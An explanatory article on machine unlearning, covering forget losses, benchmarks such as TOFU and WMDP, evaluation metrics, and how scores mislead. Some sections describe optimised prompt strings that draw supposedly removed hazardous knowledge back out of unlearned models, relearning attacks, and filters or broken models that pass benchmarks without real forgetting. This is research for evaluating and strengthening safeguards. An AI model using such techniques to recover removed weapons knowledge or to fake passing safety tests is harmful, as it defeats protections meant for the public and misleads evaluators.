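# Why unlearning algorithms struggle to forget, retain and resist attack at the same time

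## What is an unlearning algorithm asked to do, and how do the main ones work?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects its behaviour, while everything else it learned stays in place. Developers and researchers use it to honour requests to delete personal data, remove copyrighted text, undo the effects of mislabelled or poisoned training examples, and remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

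Suppose a hospital has trained a language model on its patients' records to answer doctors' questions, and one patient asks the hospital to delete her record. The hospital can easily delete her row from the database, but the model has no such row to delete. Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) a little at a time, and each adjustment builds on the ones before. By the end, her record has slightly changed a great many weights, and thousands of other records have changed the same ones.

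One sure remedy is for the hospital to take the record out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, since a model that never trained on the record can't contain any of it. But the hospital would have to repeat the whole training for every request, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) points out that this is generally infeasible for modern large language models. Somebody also has to find everything that should go, and Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that tracking down every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is a lot of work. Liu thinks it reasonable for a developer who retrains every year anyway to save up the requests and handle them in one batch, but the patient then has to wait.

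The *forget set* is the training examples, or the texts representing a body of knowledge, that the model should forget. The *retain set* is the data whose effect on the model should stay the same, which in the hospital's case is everybody else's records. The *retrained model* is the one the hospital would get by training from scratch without the forget set, and it is the standard for judging unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the aim as a model that behaves as if nobody had ever trained it on the forget set. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, so the standard is strictly a range of possible models rather than a single one.

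*Exact unlearning* produces a model from the same distribution as retraining from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Full retraining does this, and so, very nearly, do schemes that train a model in separate pieces from the outset so that only one piece needs retraining. *Approximate unlearning* edits the existing model until it resembles the retrained one. This takes far less computation but usually gives no guarantee of how close the two models are. Certified methods are the exception, since they come with a proved bound on the remaining difference. Almost all the methods researchers have tried on large language models are approximate.

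The term "unlearning" dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Most early work addressed the European "right to be forgotten", now set out in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Lawmakers had not designed that right for machine learning. A search engine can comply by dropping links from its index, but a neural network has no index. Early studies mostly used small image classifiers. Once language models were trained on much of the internet, people also wanted to remove novels, artistic styles, toxic language and instructions for making weapons, and often they could supply only a handful of examples.

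### Two tasks with one name

Because of that growth, "unlearning" now covers two different jobs. The patient wants to remove the influence of particular examples, while a developer worried about biological weapons wants to remove a body of knowledge, wherever in the training data it came from. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first job "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second. Plainer names are example removal and knowledge removal.

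The reference model for example removal is the one that would result from retraining without the listed examples, called the forget set. This definition holds even if nobody runs the retraining. The retrained model may still give correct answers about the forget set, because it can generalise from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of shapes, where the forget set holds two circles and a star. Many other circles remain but only a few stars, so the retrained model still classifies the two circles correctly but gets the star wrong. An unlearning algorithm that made the model fail on those circles would remove more than the definition requires.

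Example removal should take away only the performance that the model owes to training on those examples. Feldman proposed a memorisation score in 2020 that measures this. It is the probability that a model trained with an example predicts its label correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, since only a model that trained on that photograph would call it a chair. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, and if the forget set contains only examples like this, the algorithm should leave the model unchanged.

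Knowledge removal is far more demanding. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues sketch, the reference is a model trained without *any* of the examples that convey the knowledge, including those outside the forget set. The forget set is only a sample, and the algorithm has to generalise from it. But the full set usually cannot be written down, and a sample does not determine it. Liu's example is the fact that Joe Biden was president of the United States, which appears in news reports, books and text messages in many different wordings. Two sensible people could disagree about whether forgetting Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat, and each answer implies a different retrained model.

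Researchers also often work on language models whose training data they didn't choose and can't inspect, so the texts in the forget set may never have been in the training data. Some abilities arise from so many examples that there is no natural subset to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which they leave outside their definition. Even when people agree on what to remove, it is hard to say how the retrained model would behave. Liu asks how a language model should describe Biden, if not as a politician. A confident wrong answer, a vague one and an admission of ignorance are all plausible.

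The most widely used benchmarks fall on different sides of this line. TOFU consists of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune (further train) a model on all 200 and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors do not exist, anyone can produce the reference by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the authors to be kept. WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, and it comes without a retrained model. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the questions out of the forget set and used biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub as stand-ins, because they wanted methods that could remove a whole domain from limited samples. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Ataee and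 Triantafillou class WMDP as knowledge removal and put TOFU and the news half of MUSE closer to example removal. The Harry Potter half lies in between because its passages are specific texts but together make up one fictional world.

### The goals

Whatever the task, the edited model has to forget the target and retain everything else. The hospital's model must keep no trace of one patient's diagnosis and still perform as well as before on the other patients.

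Forgetting should also hold up on *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning test inputs that differ in form, language or context from those used during unlearning. If the hospital unlearned the record with English questions, a doctor who asks in French should not get the diagnosis either. Privacy is a separate demand. Someone who already holds a copy of the record may try *membership inference*, a test that guesses from the model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. If the hospital specialises in one disease, membership alone can reveal the diagnosis. Forgetting should also withstand *relearning*, which is further training that brings the forgotten knowledge back. Anyone with access to the weights can attempt this, or cause it by accident while adapting the model to another task. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of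 robustness as a third dimension of evaluation alongside effectiveness and utility. Unlearning must also take much less compute than retraining, or there would be no reason to use it.

How much each goal matters depends on the request. The patient cares a great deal about membership inference. For hazardous knowledge, it matters little whether a particular virology paper was in the training data, and resistance to relearning is much more important.

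### The objective most methods share

Most approximate methods continue training the existing model on a new loss, a number that the training procedure tries to make small. It has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is computed on the forget set and falls as the model forgets that material. The retain loss is computed on the retain set and rises as the model performs worse on it or drifts from its original behaviour. The weight λ (lambda), which is zero or larger, sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Training targets only forgetting when λ = 0 and barely changes the model when λ is very large.

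The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct response y after the prompt x. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of the edited model and the original, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. Minimizing the ordinary loss makes correct answers on the retain set more likely, while minimizing the divergence keeps the edited model's outputs close to the original's, even where the original was wrong.

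The formula does not include the retrained model, which defines success, because in practice nobody has one. The forget loss therefore sets a direction for training but doesn't specify when the model has forgotten the right amount. The formula also has no terms for handling out-of-distribution inputs, resisting membership inference or resisting relearning. The basic method relies on the forget and retain terms to achieve these three goals, though some newer variants change the training procedure to make forgetting harder to reverse.

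### Lowering the probability of the target text

*Gradient ascent* is the oldest and simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training performs gradient descent: it nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers −log p(y|x). Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

log p(y|x)

on the forget set, which makes the target response less and less probable. The rationale, as Zhang and colleagues put it, is that the original model came from descending on the forget and retain sets together, so climbing back up on the forget set should roughly reverse that part of the training. The weakness is that log p has no lower limit, so the loss never stops rewarding further change and the model can fall apart. *Gradient difference* adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set as a counterweight, climbing on one set while descending on the other.

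*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, puts a floor under the loss. They took it from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected response and drops the preferred one. Let r be the ratio between the probability that the current model gives to the target response and the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss for one example is then

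(2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. Unlearning starts at r = 1, and as r falls towards zero the loss falls towards zero too and can go no lower.

NPO's gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the response's current probability divided by its original probability. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the response becomes less probable. With β = 1, a response that has dropped to a ninth of its original probability gets a weight of 0.2, so training mostly affects responses that are still probable. With β = 0.1, the weight at the same point is still about 0.89, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

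Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the original model as a yardstick. It was more confident about some forget examples than about others, so driving every response the same distance below its starting point does too much to the ones it barely knew and too little to the ones it had memorised. There is a second problem, of timing. Since the edited model begins as a copy of the original, every example has a weight of about 1 in the early steps, and NPO begins life as something close to gradient ascent. Their variant, *SimNPO*, removes the original model from the formula. Where NPO has the ratio r, SimNPO has g, the n-th root of p(y|x) for a response of n tokens, which amounts to the model's typical probability per token:

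(2/β) · log(1 + gᵝ)

(The full version has an extra margin parameter, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero.) The weight on the gradient becomes 2gᵝ/(1 + gᵝ) divided by n. It depends on how confident the model is now, regardless of how confident it was before unlearning. Dividing by n gives short responses a stronger push than long ones, which Fan and colleagues want because they think long responses tend to be easier to unlearn.

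### Scrambling the internal representation

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works inside the model and ignores the final answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that forget texts produce noise there. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

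‖h(x) − c·u‖² on forget texts + α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on retain texts

Here h(x) is the edited model's representation of the text x at the chosen layer, averaged over its tokens, and h₀(x) is the original model's. The vector u has a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α plays the same role as λ. The forget term moves the representations of all hazardous texts towards the same meaningless point, while the retain term keeps those of other texts where they were. The loss needs only texts, not questions and answers, so a collection of research papers can serve as the forget set.

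Dang and colleagues explain why this makes answers wrong using an idealised case in which unlearning has succeeded and every token of a forget text arrives at the chosen layer as c·u plus a small random error. To a first approximation, the scores that the later layers assign to possible next words then follow a normal distribution. Its centre is whatever those layers compute from c·u, so it is the same for every forget text and doesn't depend on the question. The variation between prompts is mostly noise, so the model has low confidence in any word and produces wrong answers or nonsense.

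An earlier version of the method, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), used a less arbitrary target. Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some hazardous topic, subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones, and pushed the representation of forget texts along the difference. They had collected biology and computing texts for the retain set but used general Wikipedia text instead, because retain texts too close to the forget set risked teaching the removed material back. As a result, no term in the loss protects *adjacent knowledge*, meaning knowledge that should be retained but is close in subject to the forget set, such as introductory virology.

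### Training a refusal

All the losses so far push the model away from something without specifying what should replace it. *Refusal training* specifies the replacement by pairing each forget prompt with a response such as "I don't know". It minimises −log p(refusal|x), which is ordinary supervised training on new answers. One variant uses direct preference optimization in full, with the refusal as the preferred response and the true answer as the rejected one. Another adds a term that favours normal answers over refusals on the retain set, so that the model does not start refusing everything. A similar method replaces the refusal with an invented but plausible answer. Researchers who tried to remove Harry Potter from a model had GPT-4 write alternative continuations in which, say, Harry studies baking instead of magic.

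Whether training a model to refuse counts as unlearning is disputed. On its web page for *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety distinguishes unlearning from safeguards that "simply teach the model to suppress or refuse", whereas the 2025 taxonomy by Fan and colleagues counts refusal training as one of the three main families of unlearning methods. The answer seems to depend on the task. Reliable refusal may be enough if the only concern is what the model says to users, but not if the model must match one retrained without the data, which would have no particular habit of refusing questions about it.

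### Methods for image classifiers

Some even simpler methods are common for classifiers, which have a small fixed set of possible outputs. *Fine-tuning on the retain set* drops the forget loss. The developer keeps training on the data that should stay and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they are no longer trained on, to remove the rest. *Random relabelling* keeps the forget examples but trains on a randomly drawn label for each one, to break the network's association between image and label. Entrants in a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, who had to remove face images from a small network, tried both methods. They also added noise to the weights, reset the first or last few layers before fine-tuning, and re-initialised weights whose gradients on the forget and retain sets were similar.

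Random relabelling draws labels for the forget images uniformly at random, which teaches the network to be maximally unsure about them. This implicitly assumes that a classifier retrained without those images would be just as unsure. However, a retrained classifier would often recognise most of them because it learned from similar images in the retain set, just as the model retrained without two circles still recognises circles.

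## How are forgetting, retention, robustness and privacy measured, and when do the scores mislead?

Most measurements of forgetting start with accuracy on the forget set, and the right value is seldom zero. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2025) retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of its training images. The retrained classifier still got 91.4% of the missing images right, so that is the target for an unlearning method. For knowledge removal there is usually no retrained model to compare with, so researchers use chance accuracy as the target instead, which is 25% for questions with four options.

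### What the benchmarks contain

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about each of 200 invented authors. The forget set is all the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the retain set is the rest. Two more sets of questions, about real authors and the world in general, measure how far any damage spreads to the model's other knowledge.

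*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) randomly divides the BBC articles in its news half into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that no model trains on. In its books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is articles about them from a fan wiki. GPT-4 wrote questions about all of these texts.

WMDP's own questions measure only forgetting. For retention, researchers use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam whose subjects include college biology, virology and computer security.

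RWKU contains 13,131 questions about real celebrities, and the task is to make an ordinary language model forget 200 of these people. The benchmark provides only their names, so researchers have to generate the forget texts themselves. Some questions are adversarial, and others cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

Much of the field relies on a few of these benchmarks. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

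### From shared words to a statistical test

When a model answers in sentences, researchers often score the answer by the words it shares with the correct one. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the correct answer. One correct answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that has forgotten this fact and outputs the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" still scores 0.8, because it matches eight of the ten words.

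Lee and colleagues use ROUGE in two tests. To test for verbatim memory, they give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one. They also ask questions about the passage and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. On the news data, the retrained model scores 20.8 out of 100 for continuations and 33.1 for answers, so zero is the wrong target here too.

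Maini and colleagues wanted a measure that would still detect knowledge when the model no longer says the answer. Their *truth ratio* is

average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

where each probability is the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, so that length doesn't matter. They reword the correct answer because the model trained on the original wording and may favour it for that reason alone. Suppose the reworded answer gets 0.5 and the wrong ones average 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, and the model clearly knows the fact. If both figures are 0.3, the ratio is 1 and the model can't tell right from wrong.

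TOFU's main score compares these ratios, computed for every forget question, with those of the retrained model. For any cut-off, some share of each model's ratios lies below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off where the two shares differ most and converts that gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call the p-value "forget quality" (other studies use the term for other measures) and take 0.05 as the threshold for a pass. A model that had trained on all the authors got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

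A high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. With the 40 questions about two authors, a largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4, which passes easily. With the 400 questions about twenty authors, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Scores for forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

The choice of reworded answers can also make the score misleading. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from a Llama model. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, a large improvement, but the model still repeated answers from the forget set word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The test had scored only the paraphrases, and the original sentences were still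 highly probable. Cho and colleagues propose FADE, which needs no prepared answers. It samples 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and a retrained one, then compares the probabilities that the two models assign to them. Because it needs a retrained model, FADE cannot be used for WMDP.

### Measuring what the model kept

TOFU measures retention by applying three scores (probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) to three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and world facts. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result reduces it much more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight results are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48. *Replay What Matters* (2026) still uses both model utility and the p-value.

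MUSE repeats its question test on the retain set. Researchers working with WMDP usually report the average score across all 57 MMLU subjects. An unlearning method could completely erase a model's knowledge of virology and barely change that average, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that the model kept knowledge close to what was removed.

### Measuring recovery after further training

To test resistance to relearning, an evaluator trains the unlearned model a little more and measures accuracy on the forget set again. If that training uses the forget set, however, it can teach the model the material again. To reduce this problem, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, follow a procedure that divides the forget set into two parts, of 80% and 20%, that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both parts, then retrain on the larger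 one and test on the smaller one. Any gain on the smaller part should come from knowledge that was still in the weights. On WMDP's computer-security questions, a Llama model scored 57.6% before unlearning and 28.7% after RMU, which would suggest success if reported alone, but relearning raised the score to 54.6%.

Even when the test uses separate questions, the extra training can teach a model something that helps it answer them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on the other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never learned those facts and so had none to recover. The questions presumably share patterns that help with guessing. A fair test therefore gives the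 retrained model the same extra training and counts only what the unlearned model gains beyond that.

### Measuring privacy

The simplest membership-inference tests use the fact that models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. The evaluator takes the forget set and an equal number of examples the model has never seen, trains a small classifier on half of them to tell the two groups apart by loss, and tests it on the other half. If the classifier is right only 50% of the time, it can't distinguish the forgotten examples from unseen ones.

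*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls this a population test because it applies one rule to every example, which makes it weak. In the hospital's model, a routine case of flu may have a low loss even if the model was never trained on it, and a case of a very rare disease may have a high loss even if the model was, so a single cut-off misclassifies both.

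Their own test, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each record. It adapts an earlier likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA and works as follows:

1. Draw a training set that contains the record, train a model on it and run the unlearning algorithm on the record. Note the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)).
2. Train a second model on the same data without the record and note the same number.
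3. Repeat this many times and fit a normal distribution to each of the two collections of numbers.
4. Compute the number for the model under attack. If its density is f under the "unlearned" distribution and g under the "never seen" one, the probability that the record was in the training data is f/(f + g). Above one half, the attacker guesses that it was.

Suppose the unlearned models average 0 for this record and the models never trained on it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives 0.5. Then f is 0.35, g is 0.13, and the probability of membership is 0.73. The attacker succeeds because unlearning has made the model *less* confident about the record than a model never trained on it.

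Hayes and colleagues found that population tests substantially overstate how much privacy unlearning provides. But U-LiRA takes a lot of computation. The team trained 256 small image classifiers and ran unlearning on each with 40 different forget sets, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar procedure for language models as computationally infeasible. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that U-LiRA also models only forgotten and unseen examples, so it can't show whether unlearning has exposed the people whose records stayed in the training set.

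Lee and colleagues use a cheaper population test, Min-K% Prob, which scores each text by its least probable tokens. These tend to be less surprising if the model trained on the text. They compare forget texts with held-out texts and compute the AUC, which in their set-up is the share of such pairs in which the forget text is the more surprising one. A value of 0.5 means no difference. MUSE's privacy score is then

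privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

On the news data, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47. The original model's AUC is close to 0, because it almost always predicts the articles it trained on better than the held-out ones. The original model's leakage is therefore about (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100%. An unlearning method that raises the AUC to 0.47 gets a perfect score of 0. If the method raises it to 0.94, the leakage is (0.94 − 0.47)/0.47, or +100%. The model then almost always predicts the forgotten articles worse than the held-out ones, so an attacker can pick out the forgotten articles almost as easily as before.

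Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and +5%. This lets the AUC move by only about 0.02 in either direction, a narrow range for a noisy test. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob depends on how the evaluator splits the data and can vary a lot between random samples.

### When the answer format decides the result

A typical multiple-choice test compares the probabilities a model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as its answer. The model doesn't write anything, so it can do well on the test and still be useless in conversation. Maini and colleagues saw unlearned models produce gibberish after only two passes through the forget set, including an answer that ended in "running running running". They point out that a model's written answers can deteriorate while it still assigns a high probability to the correct answer, so any retention score based only on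 probabilities can miss the damage.

The question format can also change whether a model appears to have forgotten. Feng and colleagues put an optimised string of tokens in front of WMDP's biology questions to draw out knowledge that an unlearned model might still have. The model got 53.9% right when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Unlearning would therefore appear to have failed on the first test but held on the second. Evaluators should probably at least report results across several formats, as Feng and colleagues recommend.

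They also suspect that such strings can carry answers into the model. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers behind a score of 55%. That doesn't show that the string contains the answers, especially as the people who built the attack optimised it on fewer than ten questions. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, optimised a string on that copy, and then used the string on the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8% with no unlearning involved. Some of the rise may still come from knowledge that the original model had and didn't show, but an evaluator can't assume that every correct answer after an attack is knowledge the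 model failed to forget.

### Forget questions and retain questions in the same prompt

Benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set separately, but real users don't separate their questions this way. Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retrained model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts them, failed to corrupt the prompt and answered both questions correctly. Both methods had done well when the retain questions were asked alone.

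They made an even smaller change to the MMLU questions used alongside WMDP, replacing one wrong option with an irrelevant one, "SARS-CoV-2". Accuracy on college biology fell by 2% for the original model and by 20% after RMU. RMU's ordinary MMLU score is close to the original model's and doesn't reflect this larger drop.

A model can also pass a benchmark that keeps forget and retain questions separate without unlearning anything. Every TOFU question or answer contains the author's name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the forgotten names and returns a refusal when it finds one. The filter handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retain questions correctly, with no change to the model. ECO's success on WMDP had a similar source. The test software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and the word "college" appeared only in the retain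 topics. Without that line, ECO's classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Passing a test by breaking the model, or by changing very little

*Data-Unlearn-Bench* (Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) describes a trivial way to get a perfect U-LiRA score with a worthless model. The attacker tries to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones by their *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus a combined score for all the others. If unlearning produces a model that gives the same margin on every input, the attacker can only guess.

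A broken model that outputs a constant margin can pass this test because of a shortcut in how researchers run it. In the procedure as written, the comparison models are retrained, so a constant margin would stand out. In their experiments, Hayes and colleagues instead used comparison models that had unlearned *other* examples, so the same damage appears on both sides. Rinberg and colleagues prefer a measure called KLoM, which compares the margins of about 100 unlearned models with those of about 100 retrained ones, example by example. KLoM penalises a broken model because the retrained models aren't broken.

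MUSE contains a real case of the same problem. Plain gradient ascent on the news data had a privacy leakage of 5.2%, by far the best of the eight methods, but it scored 0 on the retain questions. The model had collapsed and predicted forgotten and unseen articles about equally badly.

Other methods get excellent scores on accuracy-type tests while changing very little of the network. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) examined the internal representations of large image classifiers after unlearning. Some of the leading methods had merely modified the last layer, which turns the representation into a label, and the rest of the network still represented images much as before. Anyone with the weights could presumably train a new last layer and recover the forgotten classes.

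Shi and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in the outputs by computing a *prediction set* for each image, which is the set of labels that are plausible given the classifier's error rate on fresh data. On average, this set still contained the true label for 54.6% of the forgotten images that the classifier got wrong. They call this "fake unlearning", but their average includes the retrained model, for which the figure was 30.6% or 57.3% depending on the size of the forget set. A model that was never trained on an image can still rank its true label second, so only the excess over the retrained model is evidence of a failure to forget.

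### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 metrics on two criteria, using more than 450 models whose history they knew. They worked with a small Llama model and the version of TOFU that removes 20 authors, and they released the models.

A metric is *faithful* if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget set in various forms, such as biographies and reworded questions, and 30 on similar material without the target facts. Faithfulness is the share of pairs, one model from each group, in which the model that has the knowledge gets the higher knowledge score.

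A metric is *robust* if its results hold up after the model is changed. The test used about 400 unlearned models, excluding those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that didn't count as unlearned by the metric in the first place. One change was to store the weights at lower precision (4 bits each), which adds no knowledge, so the knowledge score shouldn't rise. The other was relearning, which means training further on the forget set. The score for this change was the retrained model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned one 0.4, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model was partly recovering old knowledge that the metric had missed.

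| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K% Prob) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of the correct answer an evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation, the runner-up, is the share of tokens in the answer that the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but much less robust. The membership tests were also faithful, but models that passed them often failed after relearning or when run at lower precision. These results come from one model with a billion weights and one benchmark about invented authors,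 and a metric that works well there may not work for a diffuse body of knowledge like virology.

### Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

A good metric doesn't make a comparison fair. Almost every unlearning method has a setting for how hard it pushes, such as the weight λ on the retain loss or the number of training steps, and pushing harder usually costs retention. Take two invented methods and a model that starts with 60% accuracy on the forget set and 70% on the retain set:

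| Method and setting | Forget accuracy (lower is better) | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, as published | 30% | 60% |
| B, as published | 45% | 64% |
| A, weakened to match B | 45% | 68% |
| B, strengthened to match A | 30% | 52% |

In the published results, B retains 64% and A retains 60%, but B has also forgotten less. When both methods bring forget accuracy down to 45%, A retains 68% and B 64%, and A's lead is larger still at 30%. Changing only how strongly the methods are applied therefore reverses their ranking for retention.

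Published comparisons often report retain scores without controlling for how much each method forgot. Lee and colleagues stopped gradient ascent, NPO and their variants when the retain score fell below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if it never did. The six methods under this rule ended with scores between 0 and 54.6 on questions about the forgotten news articles, so their retain scores were measured at very different levels of forgetting. Maini and colleagues instead plot forgetting against utility throughout training, so readers can compare two methods at any level of forgetting that both reach. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the most important comparison is at the retrained model's level of forgetting, if a retrained model exists.

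## Does any method do well on every measure at once?

In four comparisons published between 2024 and 2026, no unlearning method for language models did well on every goal tested. A few methods for image classifiers came close after careful tuning, but the researchers didn't check whether further training would bring the forgotten images back.

### Image classifiers

The 2023 NeurIPS competition produced several of the strongest image methods. The winning entry, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (FCS), first trains the network to be unsure about the forget images. It then alternates between training the network to separate its outputs on forget images from those on retain images and training it normally on the retain set. Masked-Small-Gradients (MSG), which came second, adds up the gradients from descending on the retain set and ascending on the forget set, re-initialises the weights with the smallest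 totals, and trains on the retain set. Convolution-Transpose (CT), which came fifth, is much simpler. It swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the convolutional layers, which scrambles much of what the network has learned, and then repairs the network by training on the retain set.

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested the top seven entries and eleven other methods on nine combinations of five image collections and two network designs. They ran every method from ten random starting points and always removed a random tenth of the training images. One of their two main scores, retention deviation, is the sum of the gaps between a method's accuracy and the retrained model's on the retain, forget and test images, with each gap divided by the retrained model's accuracy. The other measures how close a membership-inference test comes to random guessing.

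The methods were sorted into a best, a middle and a worst group for each score. MSG was in the best group in eight of the nine combinations for retention deviation and in all nine for membership inference. The corresponding counts were seven and nine for CT, eight and six for plain fine-tuning on the retain set, and only six and five for FCS, the competition's winner. Gradient ascent was never in the best group for either score.

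Results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, show how much those counts can hide:

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership test (50% = guessing) | Speed relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% | 1× |
| CT | 99% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 11.8× |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 98% | 55% | 54% | 50% | 5.2× |
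| FCS | 98% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 3.0× |
| MSG | 91% | 38% | 38% | 50% | 4.5× |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 55% | 40.0× |

After MSG, the membership test does no better than guessing, but the network also loses almost a third of its accuracy on new images. MSG's retention deviation is 0.09 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.71, ten times CT's 0.07. Although MSG was consistently good, it was not on the trade-off frontier in any of the nine combinations. The frontier is the set of methods that no other method beats on both scores, and CT and fine-tuning were each on it three times.

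CT's results are about as close to the retrained model's as any in these comparisons. CT and MSG also held up against U-LiRA, the stronger per-image attack, in a test on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. But Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings per method and picked the one that best matched the retrained model's accuracy and resisted a membership test. That selection requires the retrained model, and a developer who already had it would use it instead of unlearning. The task was also fairly mild, because a random tenth of the images contains no subject that the rest doesn't cover. The network only has to treat those images like any others it hasn't seen.

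Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, took the settings from the original publications instead of searching for better ones. They tested 21 approximate methods on CIFAR-10, first removing 1,000 random images from all ten categories and then removing one whole category:

| Method | Random images: test accuracy | Random images: forget accuracy | Whole category: test accuracy | Whole category: forget accuracy |
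|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 92.9% | 90.1% | 84.2% | 0% |
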